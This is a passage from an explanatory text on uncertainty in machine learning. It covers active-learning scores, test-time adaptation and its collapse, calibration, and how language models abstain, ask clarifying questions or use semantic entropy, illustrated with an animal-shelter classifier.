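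*BatchBALD* (2019) points out that BALD was designed to choose one label at a time, with retraining after each. Retraining a large network after every label is too slow, so people usually label a batch of the highest-scoring inputs and add up their scores. Ten photographs like C would then seem to provide 7.14 bits of information, although the only open question is which pair of networks is right, and answering it provides 1 bit. Scoring the batch jointly removes this double counting but takes more computation.

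BALD can also be useful when it poorly estimates reducible uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes experiments where total entropy was closer than BALD to the eventual fall in predictive uncertainty, yet BALD led to better label choices. The paper suggests that BALD tracks how much the next label will reveal about the parameters more closely than it tracks the long-run reduction. A score for choosing labels may therefore need to be accurate only about the short-term effect of labelling.

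### Labels for the inputs that matter

A label can provide information about the parameters without improving the predictions somebody needs. Suppose the shelter's pool comes from the web and includes a cartoon of a cat, though the shelter will never have to classify a cartoon. Networks 1 and 3 give it a "cat" probability of 99%, while networks 2 and 4 give it 1%. Its BALD score is 0.919 bits, higher than the 0.714 for photograph C, so BALD selects the cartoon first.

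*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A model has to predict a curve at inputs between 0 and 1, but all the candidate inputs for labelling lie far outside that interval and far from one another. Each label gives about half a bit of information about the curve at its own location. As more labels are added at locations further away, the total information grows without limit, but the information about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

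Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), requires a sample of target inputs, meaning inputs like those on which the model will be used. For a candidate with unknown label *y* and a random target with unknown label *y*\*, the score is

EPIG = E[H(*y*\*) − H(*y*\* given *y*)],

where the average runs over the targets and over the labels the candidate might have. It is the mutual information between the candidate's label and a target's label, instead of between the candidate's label and the parameters. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by MacKay.

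Suppose 10% of the photographs the shelter expects show the new breed and the rest show tabbies. All four networks agree on the tabbies, but for the new breed networks 1 and 2 favour "cat" and networks 3 and 4 favour "dog", as they do for C. If the label of C is "cat", the forecast probability of "cat" for another animal of the breed rises from 50% to 90.5%, and the entropy of that forecast falls by 0.547 bits, from 1 to 0.453. The forecasts for tabbies don't change, so the EPIG score of C is a tenth of 0.547 bits, or 0.055 bits.

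A "cat" label for the cartoon would favour networks 1 and 3 over 2 and 4. But networks 1 and 3 disagree about the new breed, so its forecast would stay at 50%, and the cartoon scores zero:

| Candidate | Total entropy (bits) | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (blurred) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (new breed) | 1 | 0.714 | 0.055 |
| Cartoon | 1 | 0.919 | 0 |
| D (hairless cat, networks agree on "dog") | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |

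The target inputs need no labels, so the shelter can use its recent photographs. If privacy rules prevent the staff from labelling those, they can label photographs from the web instead and still choose the ones that help most with the shelter's own. Bickford Smith and colleagues also describe a method for cases where the pool has the wrong class proportions but the right ones are known. It draws targets from the pool with weights that correct the proportions, using the model's predictions to estimate each input's class. However, last month's photographs will not represent a breed that first arrives next month.

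### EPIG against BALD

Bickford Smith and colleagues first tested the two scores, BALD and EPIG, on an artificial problem with two classes and two-dimensional inputs. Each run started with two labelled examples per class and ended at 50 labels, with 100 runs per method. BALD kept selecting points at the extremes. Larger pools contained more of these points, and BALD's final accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution, so BALD can fail this way without any shift.

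The next experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 300 labels and 20 runs per method. In one version, the pool and the test data contained all ten digits equally. In another, the test data were balanced, but each digit from 5 to 9 was ten times as common in the pool as each digit from 0 to 4. In a third, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool still contained all ten digits, so 80% of its images were irrelevant and could only be labelled "neither".

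EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions, and its lead over BALD was by far the largest where most of the pool was irrelevant. It kept most of this advantage even when the target inputs came from the pool itself. On three other datasets, covering telescope readings, satellite images and speech, EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. These are small problems by current standards.

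*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) applied EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many artificial tables. These models take labelled rows as part of their input, so a new label changes their predictions without retraining. To find out what a label would do, one can add the row with each possible label and see how the predictions change. Frey tested this on twenty datasets, adding ten labels at a time up to 100, with ten runs each. Performance was measured by Cohen's κ, which is accuracy corrected for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

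The EPIG-based method reached an average κ of 0.578, which was 0.042 above random choice, and it beat random choice on 16 of the 20 datasets. It typically needed 63% of the labels that random choice used to reach the same result. But choosing the rows whose two most likely classes were closest in probability, a simple measure of total uncertainty, gave about two thirds of the improvement. A shortcut did about as well as the full calculation in an eighth of the time. It found the targets with the least certain predictions and labelled the most similar row in the pool for each.

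The best method also changed as labels accumulated. On the eight datasets with the largest pools, with 1% of the pool labelled, a method that spread its choices across the more uncertain rows reached 60% of the κ available from the fully labelled pool, compared with 51% for the EPIG-based method. With 10% labelled, the EPIG-based method led by 87% to 82%. Frey explains that with very few labels, the model's predictions are too uninformative to guide the search. A model first applied to a new breed may be in a similar position, so spreading the first labels widely seems a sensible start. However, these tests involved no distribution shift, and the EPIG-based method used the unlabelled test rows, while the simpler methods did not.

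### When random choice does as well

The clearest negative result comes from visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods, including BALD and total entropy, with five models on four datasets. They started with 5% to 50% of the data labelled and added 10% of the pool in each round. Apart from a slight gain for one model on one small dataset, the methods did no better than random choice, and some did worse.

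To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole dataset and recorded its confidence in each correct answer throughout training. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low the whole time. Many of these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something the picture didn't show, such as what a car's emblem stands for. Others were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The selection methods tended to pick these examples because the models' uncertainty about them stayed high, so early labels went to questions the models could not learn to answer.

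When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn from, the selection methods became up to two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing only 10% helped much less. These results support their explanation, but removing examples this way isn't a practical remedy, because they needed labels for the whole pool to decide what to remove. On the largest set of human-written questions, any method also had little to gain, since labelling the whole pool instead of half raised accuracy by only 2%.

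These failures are hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. A question about a word on a sign is unambiguous, and a model that could read would answer it, so the uncertainty is epistemic in the broad sense. But more labels of the same sort do not reduce it for a model that cannot read. A developer can check for this problem by labelling a small group of similar inputs, training on half and testing on the other half. If accuracy on the second half does not improve, the system should stop requesting such labels and abstain on those inputs.

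Even when choosing which inputs to label improves accuracy, uncertainty may not be the most useful criterion. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% with random choice, 62.8% with BALD and 63.4% with a rule that chose the inputs with the least confident predictions. Core-set selection, which spreads labels over the input space and ignores uncertainty, reached 64.0%. BADGE, which selects inputs that are uncertain and different from each other, had the highest accuracy at 64.6%. In the *probly* benchmark, most specialised methods also did no better than random choice on tabular data.

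Recent results under distribution shift are mixed:

- *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tried to improve predictions of the formation energy of materials outside the training distribution. In five repeated runs, random choice did as well as or better than choosing the most uncertain materials with the two kinds of tree-based model tested. Rescaling the uncertainties to improve their calibration hardly changed the results, because it left the ranking almost unchanged.
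- *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) adapted a model from one set of measurements to another under changing temperatures. Choosing uncertain examples improved its detection score faster than random choice and to a higher final level, in both directions of transfer.
- *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) selected images for a model that outlines defects. When only 5% of the images in the pool showed defects, total entropy and core-set selection reached about three times the score of random choice. With more defects in the pool, the advantage was much smaller. The difference in class proportions between the pool and the test data hardly affected it.

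The gain with defects may be large because defects are rare. A random sample of 100 images from that pool contains about five with defects, so a score that ranks those images higher can multiply the number of useful labels. A new breed at the shelter would also be rare, but the score would help only if it ranked that breed highly. The materials study shows that a score may not be good enough on unfamiliar data, where it is needed.

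New classes cause another problem. If all four networks label a rabbit "dog", its BALD score is close to zero, so the system is unlikely to request a label. If they disagree and the system does request one, the model cannot use the answer "rabbit" until somebody adds a class for it.

### Finding confident errors

None of the scores in the earlier table selects the hairless cat, photograph D, and more rounds of the loop don't help, because each round selects only inputs for which the current model's uncertainty is high. The simplest safeguard is to use part of the labeling budget for randomly chosen inputs. If 2% of arriving photographs show hairless cats and the shelter labels 20 random photographs a month, it has a 33% chance of finding at least one in the first month and an 87% chance within five months. Once it finds one, it can search for similar photographs and label those too.

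Training can also reinforce an error that the system never checks. Dymond describes how labelling a nearby example may make the model more certain of a wrong prediction, so that its errors increase while its uncertainty falls. A method by Aljundi and colleagues (2020) addresses this by provisionally updating the model as if each prediction were correct, then measuring its errors on a small labelled set. If the errors rise, the prediction was probably wrong and is worth checking. In the tests Dymond reports, this method beat its competitors on three of four image datasets when some classes were much rarer than others. For the shelter, it would work only if the small labelled set included examples that the mistake about hairless cats would affect.

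### Keeping a fair sample

A sample chosen because the model was uncertain does not represent the inputs the system receives. Suppose the shelter labels 80 photographs chosen by uncertainty score and 20 chosen at random, and the model is wrong on 32 of the first group and 2 of the second. The combined error rate is 34%, but the random photographs suggest that the rate in normal use is about 10%. Labels from handovers have the same bias, because they also come from cases where the model was unsure.

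The shelter should therefore estimate accuracy and set its thresholds using only the random labels. Twenty are too few for a precise estimate, since two errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%. The shelter can combine labels from several months if conditions have not changed much. It also has to keep these photographs out of training, or they will make the updated model look better than it is.

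Bias in the training sample can be useful, as it was when the selection methods chose more images with defects, but it can also change how often the model predicts each class. If half of the labelled photographs show the new breed but only 1% of arriving animals belong to it, the retrained networks may predict it too often. Comparing each class's share of the predictions with its share of the randomly sampled labels would reveal this.

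### Unreliable labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct, but a system that looks for difficult inputs will often choose ones that people also find difficult. The staff may not recognize a breed that is new to the system, and two people can give different but correct answers to a vague question about a shelf.

A developer can check this by sending a share of the chosen inputs to two or three people who don't see one another's answers. If they disagree much more often on these inputs than on random ones, the score may be selecting ambiguous inputs instead of gaps in the model's knowledge. The disagreement may also mean that the labellers need a second photograph or an expert. Repeating a label helps only if people make different mistakes, so it won't correct a wrong belief about the breed that they all share. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors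 are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, but this takes three times as many labels.

### Forgetting after an update

Training a network on new examples can lower its accuracy on the kinds it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even a small loss on familiar inputs can outweigh a large gain on new ones if the new ones are rare. Suppose training on new labels raises accuracy on an unfamiliar breed from 50% to 95% but lowers accuracy on all other animals from 95% to 93%. If the breed makes up 1% of the animals the network sees, overall accuracy rises by 0.45 percentage points from the gain and falls by nearly 2 from the loss.

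Retraining on all the old and new data largely avoids this forgetting, if the shelter has kept the old data and has enough computing power. For networks that learn continuously from a stream, the remedies Dymond lists are to restrict how far the weights move, to store some memorable old examples and train on them again, or to change the architecture to make room for new information. In a design by von Oswald and colleagues, a second network generates the weights for each task from a short code, so training does not need to revisit all the old data. Frey's tabular models never change their weights, so they avoid this kind of forgetting, although new rows can still worsen their predictions on familiar inputs.

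Every updated model should be tested on a fixed set of familiar inputs as well as on new ones, with separate results for each class and condition. The test should also measure calibration and the error rate above the system's confidence threshold. An 85% threshold that gave a 3% error rate with the old networks may give a different rate with the updated ones, even if overall accuracy is the same.

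## Active responses that adapt without labels

Labelling photographs takes shelter staff time, but unlabelled ones arrive all day with no extra work. Some methods update a model using only these, and in early tests they cut errors by more than half. But most of them treat the model's confidence as evidence that its predictions are correct, so they can also increase its confidence in wrong predictions.

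### What unlabelled inputs can show

The shelter can use a week of winter photographs to measure how much darker the pictures have become and whether they fall into distinct groups, but not whether the correct labels have changed. Suppose a model sorts animals into "ready for adoption" and "needs a vet", and the vet tightens the rules for older dogs. The photographs look the same under both sets of rules, so a method that uses only photographs produces the same model either way, and that model must be wrong about some older dogs under one set of rules. Dymond therefore recommends adapting without labels only if the correct labels are the same in both settings.

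Under covariate shift this condition holds, but the photographs still don't show what each group means. If the dim pictures form two groups, the groups may be cats and dogs, or animals photographed indoors and outdoors.

### Adapting before deployment

In domain adaptation, developers usually train a model on labelled data from the old environment and unlabelled data from the new one. In one family of methods that Dymond describes, a second network learns to predict which environment a picture came from, using the model's internal representation of it. The model learns to label the old pictures correctly while making the second network fail. If it succeeds, bright and dim cats should have similar internal representations. The method can fail if the class proportions differ between the environments. If the winter pictures include many more cats, a model that forces the two sets to match overall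 may have to represent some dim cats like bright dogs.

Domain adaptation needs the old training data, a collection of new inputs and a lot of computing power. Dymond adds that developers must know which environment to prepare for. The shelter could therefore use domain adaptation to prepare for winter, which comes every year, but not for a lens that cracks unexpectedly.

### Adapting after deployment

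Test-time adaptation starts once the model is in use, and updates it on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many of these methods build on the one that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced. Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each internal channel, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. For each batch of inputs, Tent does the following:

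1. Run the batch through the network, replacing the means and standard deviations from training with those of the batch.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions, and how each scale and shift would have to change to lower it.
4. Move the scales and shifts a small step in that direction, and use them for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

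The first step alone can undo some shifts. Suppose a channel that responds to brightness had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in training, and in winter these fall to 0.2 and 0.1. With the old statistics, a value of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.5)/0.2 = −1, which is unusually dark, but with the new ones it becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = +1, which is bright for a winter photograph. The batch has to be representative, though. If it contains only black kittens, the layer will treat black fur as average.

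Wang and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, an unadapted network mislabelled 40.8% of the pictures. New normalisation statistics cut this to 17.3%, and Tent, which also lowers the entropy, cut it to 14.3%. Nearly 90% of the improvement therefore came from the new statistics, which use no uncertainty estimate. On ImageNet-C, the same kind of test with ImageNet pictures, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

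Tent lowers the entropy of a model's predictions because confident predictions are more often right. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where predictions with lower entropy had a lower error rate. But this is true only on average, while Tent lowers entropy across all predictions, including wrong ones.

### How errors reinforce themselves

Suppose a network gives "dog" 90% for a photograph of a cat. With two classes, the probability *p* depends on a single number, the logit *z*, which is the logarithm of the odds: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. As *z* increases, the entropy in nats changes at the rate

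−*z* × *p* × (1 − *p*) = −2.197 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.198.

A step of size 1 that lowers the entropy therefore raises *z* to 2.395 and the probability of "dog" to 91.6%. After ten such steps, the probability is 97.4%. The calculation does not use the correct label, so it would be the same if the animal were a dog. A single step of the same size towards the correct label would have lowered the probability of "dog" to 79%.

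In a real network, each step changes scales and shifts that affect every photograph. This can help when most confident predictions are right, because a change that strengthens the prediction "cat" for clear photographs of cats may also correct the prediction for a dim one. When many confident predictions are wrong, a step can make the network misclassify more photographs, and the next update then uses those wrong predictions.

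*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes both phases of entropy minimization as clustering. It shows that lowering entropy at first groups the new inputs around sensible starting points from the original training. After many steps, or from a bad start, the model overfits the new inputs, and their representations drift away from those of the training classes. The shift itself can cause a bad start. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, a shift could merge the groups of different classes before adaptation began, so lowering entropy reinforced the wrong groupings.

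Wang and colleagues reported a failure of this sort themselves. A network trained on handwritten digits mislabelled 71.3% of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. A domain adaptation method that kept training on the labelled digits alongside the unlabelled house numbers mislabelled 38.7%.

A useless model can minimize entropy. A network that labels every photograph "dog" with 100% confidence, for example, has an entropy of zero. When adaptation leaves a network predicting only a few classes, whatever the input, researchers call this model collapse.

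### Skipping unreliable inputs

One remedy is to learn only from predictions that seem reliable. EATA (Niu and colleagues, 2022) ignores inputs whose predictions have entropy above a threshold. According to *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which sets the threshold at 0.4 times the maximum possible entropy, EATA also counts lower-entropy predictions more heavily, skips those that resemble earlier ones, and penalises large changes from the model's original weights.

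With two classes, this threshold would exclude every prediction below about 92% confidence. It would skip photograph B, the blurred one, which is sensible because 50% is already the right forecast. But it would accept the 99% "dog" forecast for photograph D, the hairless cat. EATA's formula would give D a weight of 1.25, more than the 1.08 for the ordinary tabby at 95%.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would not fix this. Adaptation should skip both B and C, since making the forecast for C's unfamiliar breed more confident would mean choosing a class without evidence. The ensemble's total uncertainty is high for both, so they are already excluded. D is not excluded because both of its uncertainty estimates are low.

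SAR, a later method by Niu and colleagues, also skips high-entropy inputs. It looks for weights around which small changes have little effect on the loss, so that a few misleading inputs do less damage, and it restores the original model when it detects a collapse. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) tested skipping alone by running Tent only on the lowest-entropy predictions. Accuracy still rose briefly and then fell.

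### Lowering entropy conservatively

Zhang and colleagues propose COME, a method that lets a model become more decisive without becoming more confident in a class. Like an evidential network, COME treats the model's outputs as imaginary counts. If the counts are 9 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the forecast is 90% "dog", and COME divides it into 80% belief in "dog", none in "cat" and 20% "don't know". With counts of 90 and 10, the forecast is still 90%, but "don't know" falls to 2%. COME then lowers the entropy of all three values, so a model can also satisfy the objective by moving towards "don't know".

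The counts have a weak basis, because ordinary training rewards only the final probabilities and so does not distinguish 9 and 1 from 90 and 10. COME has a second component, which removes the incentive to increase the overall size of the network's raw scores. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately by adding them to Tent on ImageNet-C:

| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst corruption |
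|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| With "don't know" only | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| With the limit on scores only | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| With both | 61.2% | 51.7% |

Nearly all the average gain came from the limit on scores. Explicit uncertainty mattered mainly in the worst case, and only when combined with the limit.

The limit on confidence depends on how confident the model already was. If the raw scores are 2.2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the confidence is 90%, and no pair of scores of the same overall size gives more than 96%. For the hairless cat, the model's confidence starts at 99%, and the maximum is above 99.8%. COME can therefore slow the growth of new overconfidence, but it does little about existing overconfidence.

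In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 kinds of corruption one after another without restarting. An unadapted network averaged 39.8% accuracy. SAR averaged only 30.4%, because it dropped to 0.1% when the fog images arrived and never got above about 3% again. SAR averaged 65.1% when COME's objective replaced ordinary entropy.

### Long streams and resets

Press and colleagues built a much longer test. Each run contains 7.5 million corrupted ImageNet pictures, ten times as many as the previous standard. One corruption fades in as another fades out, much as fog turns to rain, while the difficulty for an unadapted network stays constant. They ran it at three levels of difficulty, with these average accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used image network:

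| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent ended up far less accurate than the unadapted network. Updating only the statistics was safe because nothing carries over from one batch to the next, so errors cannot accumulate. EATA did well here, but with a vision transformer its accuracy on the medium runs was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

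RDumb, a simple baseline from Press and colleagues, selects and weights inputs as EATA does but drops the penalty on changing the network's weights. Instead, it restores the original network every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. This limits how long errors can accumulate without trying to recognise them. Without the resets, the same procedure scored 41.4%, 1.1% and 0.2%.

Shorter tests can miss a collapse. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) found that CoTTA, which averages its predictions over altered copies of each picture, kept improving through repeated cycles of paintings, clip art and sketches, while Tent quickly got worse. In the longer runs by Press and colleagues, which last about 117,000 batches, CoTTA fell to 14.9% even at the easy level. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse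 in three methods over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, and Tent improved from 74.4% to 76.4% when Gaussian noise appeared a second time. Adaptation can therefore be useful for a while even when it would eventually fail.

Resetting the network on a fixed schedule discards useful changes along with harmful ones, and a reset may come too late to stop a fast collapse. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset the network only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have recently been. They restore the layers nearest the output first, since corruption from wrong labels tends to begin there, and restore more layers when the concentration is more extreme. In one hard run, the correlation between this concentration and the loss of accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

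The signal requires no labels, but it can't distinguish a collapse from a real change in the mix of animals. If a kennel closes and forty dogs arrive in a day, a correct model will also predict "dog" almost every time. Lim and colleagues argue that resetting still makes sense in that case, because such a batch would bias the update. In their experiment, allowing more false alarms improved accuracy.

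They applied their method to ROID, which repeatedly blends the adapted weights with the original ones. The combination reached 22.2% accuracy on the hard runs, compared with 15.4% for ROID with resets on a fixed schedule and 12.5% for ROID alone. They chose their settings on a small part of one of the hard streams, so some of this advantage may come from tuning, but the method also did best on three other benchmarks.

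The rerun also gave different results for older remedies. EATA scored 0.8% on the hard runs, below the unadapted network's 1.3%, although Press and colleagues had measured 8.7%. Adding COME to ROID cut accuracy on the easy runs from 49.9% to 0.1%, which Lim and colleagues attribute to COME having no mechanism to prevent collapse. Zhang and colleagues had worked mainly with vision transformers, while Lim and colleagues used ResNet-50, so the type of network may matter as well as the length of the test. In either case, good results over 15 corruptions are not enough evidence to deploy a method permanently.

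### Asking for a few labels

Filters and resets rely on the model's own outputs, so they cannot detect when a stable, confident prediction is wrong. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui et al., 2024) combines adaptation with requests for labels on some of the incoming data. In the example of the cat classified as a dog with 90% probability, one labelled step undid more than the first several unlabelled steps had added.

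The number of labels grows with the stream, so one label for every batch of 64 pictures adds up to about 117,000 labels over 7.5 million pictures. As in ordinary active learning, some labels should go to randomly chosen pictures, and here those labels can also be used to check whether adaptation is still helping.

### Calibration after adaptation

Dymond's complaint that adaptation research neglects confidence applies to *Tent*, whose main results are error rates even though the method works by changing confidence. It applies less well to recent work, whose findings support his concern.

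Adaptation can raise accuracy without making errors easier to spot. In the test with 15 successive corruptions, Tent raised average accuracy from 39.8% to 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of correct predictions that a confidence threshold would flag when set to catch 95% of the errors. That share was 68.4% before adaptation, 71.8% after adaptation with Tent, and 67.1% with COME.

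Calibration can get much worse during adaptation. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with one unchanging kind of noise, and calibration error had tripled by the end. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also reports that calibration error tends to rise as adapted models overtake the original in accuracy. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), lowering entropy increased confidence faster under more severe corruption, which is the reverse of graceful degradation. That paper's method does not use entropy as an objective, and its calibration error fell during adaptation.

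Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that adaptation itself causes the overconfidence, in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*. They applied four adaptation methods to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, and tested it on a set of difficult natural photographs. They looked only at the pictures whose predicted label stayed the same after adaptation, which were 61% to 90% of the total. Accuracy on these pictures could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and calibration error by 9 to 20 points.

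Such an increase can turn a useful abstention into an error. Suppose the shelter's model labels 100 dim photographs with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. Handing them all to an expert who makes no mistakes incurs a total loss of 200. If adaptation raises the confidence to 90% without changing any labels, the system labels them all itself, and its 30 errors incur a total loss of 300.

Jiang and colleagues correct this by keeping the original model for comparison. Whenever an adapted prediction has lower entropy than the original one for the same input, they raise its temperature until the entropies match. If the original model gave "dog" 70% and the adapted one gives it 90%, the corrected confidence is 70%. The correction doesn't change the predicted label, so if adaptation changed the answer to "cat" at 90%, it becomes "cat" at 70%. Across five adaptation methods and 15 datasets, this gave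 the lowest average calibration error of the corrections they compared. But it assumes that the original uncertainty was reasonable, so the hairless cat would still be classified as a dog with 99% confidence. It also removes any extra confidence that may be justified because adaptation made the model more accurate.

Nam and colleagues replace the model's confidence with a new score instead of restoring it. They make 20 altered versions of each input's internal representation, changing features related to style, such as contrast, and count how often the label stays the same. They then lower this score if the label also stays the same when they scramble the content, since such a label can't depend much on what the picture shows. If the label is unchanged in 18 of 20 style changes and 2 of 20 content changes, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 81%.

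On CIFAR-100 images with continually changing corruption, ResNet-50 had calibration errors of 47% to 55% across five adaptation methods when its temperature was fitted to familiar data. The new scores reduced the errors to between 4% and 8%. However, these were corrupted images of known classes, and changing the contrast of a hairless cat's picture would probably not stop the network from calling it a dog.

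Adaptation researchers now measure confidence more often, and some report it routinely. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), for example, gives calibration error alongside accuracy on three benchmarks. The gap that Dymond pointed to remains in the longest tests, where Press and colleagues and Lim and colleagues judge methods mainly by accuracy. The best result for ResNet-50 on the hard runs is 22%. These figures don't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

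## Language models that abstain, ask or look things up

A classifier that adapts to unlabelled winter photographs can learn only from those photographs, but a chatbot can get new information during a conversation. It can ask the user what an unclear request means or search for a fact it lacks. In Dymond's terms, these responses are passive because the model stays fixed, but they reduce uncertainty as an active response does.

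Chatbots run on large language models, networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. The shelter knows which photographs its networks trained on, but people who use a language model rarely know what text it learned from, so they can't easily tell whether a question is unlike its training data. In free text, the probability of an output also no longer indicates confidence in the answer. A classifier has one output for "cat", while a language model can word the same answer in hundreds of ways and may give each wording a low probability.

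### Matching the response to the cause

Suppose the shelter sets up a chatbot for people who adopt its animals. Language models normally choose words partly at random, so the shelter can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. They may differ for quite different reasons:

| Question | Why the answers differ | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| How much prednisone should I give my dog, at 5 mg per kg? | The dose depends on her weight, which the user left out | Ask what she weighs |
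| When did the shelter open? | The model never learned the date | Look it up, or abstain |
| What is a good name for a black cat? | Many answers are good | Suggest one |

The prednisone question is adapted from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models recognise questions they should not answer directly. A system that abstained whenever its answers varied would rightly withhold a dose, but it would also refuse to name a cat. Asking the user would help with the dose but not with the opening date, which the user presumably doesn't know either.

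For missing facts, many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this lets hospitals base answers on sources approved beforehand, and the system can refuse more safely when those sources contain no evidence. But the answer then depends on the documents being correct. If the shelter's records give the wrong opening date, the chatbot may repeat it every time, and comparing several answers would not expose the mistake.

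### Uncertainty that a question can remove

No amount of extra training data would reveal the dog's weight, so the uncertainty about it seems aleatoric, yet the system can remove it by asking the user one question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue from such cases that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic does not suit systems that interact with people. At any point in a conversation, some uncertainty can be called aleatoric because no model could resolve it from the text so far, or epistemic because the system could still ask another question. They cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the label is the modeller's choice and only communicates which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

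Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers use conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty even outside conversational settings. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under measures based on disagreement, such as mutual information, but close to zero under definitions based on how many explanations remain possible, because the forecaster has ruled out every bias in between.

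Their argument is a good reason to distrust the labels, but the calculation behind them still works. Hüllermeier and Waegeman already made the division depend on which inputs are available, and an expected-loss calculation can treat a clarifying question like any other source of information. Suppose a shelter closes at six on weekdays and at four at weekends, and a user asks a chatbot when it closes. The user is equally likely to mean a weekday or a weekend, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time once it knows which. If we assign a loss of 10 to a wrong answer and a loss of 1 to a question, because it tries the user's patience, the expected loss is 5 for answering at once and 1.5 for asking first (1 for the question and 0.5 for the remaining errors).

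Here the chatbot could also give both closing times instead of asking, but this wouldn't work for a question with twenty meanings. Kirchhof and colleagues warn against very long answers that cover every possibility, and against asking so many questions that the user gives up. They call for research on choosing good follow-up questions. This resembles active learning, except that the aim is to answer the current user rather than to improve the model for later ones. The choice of question also has to account for what the user knows, since someone who adopted a dog yesterday may not know its weight.

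Real questions are often ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Min and colleagues found that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, were ambiguous. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film was released has different answers for different countries.

### Entropy over meanings

To choose a response automatically, a system first needs some measure of how much its answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed one that ignores differences in wording. Their method has three steps:

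1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups instead of the individual wordings.

Suppose the chatbot gives ten answers about when the shelter opened, all worded differently. Five mean 1987, three mean 1992 and two mean 2001. The semantic entropy is

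−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.49 bits.

If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, even if all ten answers meant 1987. Grouping them by meaning would reduce it to zero in that case. This version counts answers, so it also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed similarly.

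Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the model's internal representations to predict its errors reached 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this weakness under distribution shift because it needs no labelled examples of errors. These results measure the method's improvement on models that are now old, so they don't establish how well it would detect a current model's errors.

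The grouping step can go wrong. When asked when a television service launched, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the correct answer as unreliable. The difference between a year and a full date would matter to some users, but it probably doesn't matter here.

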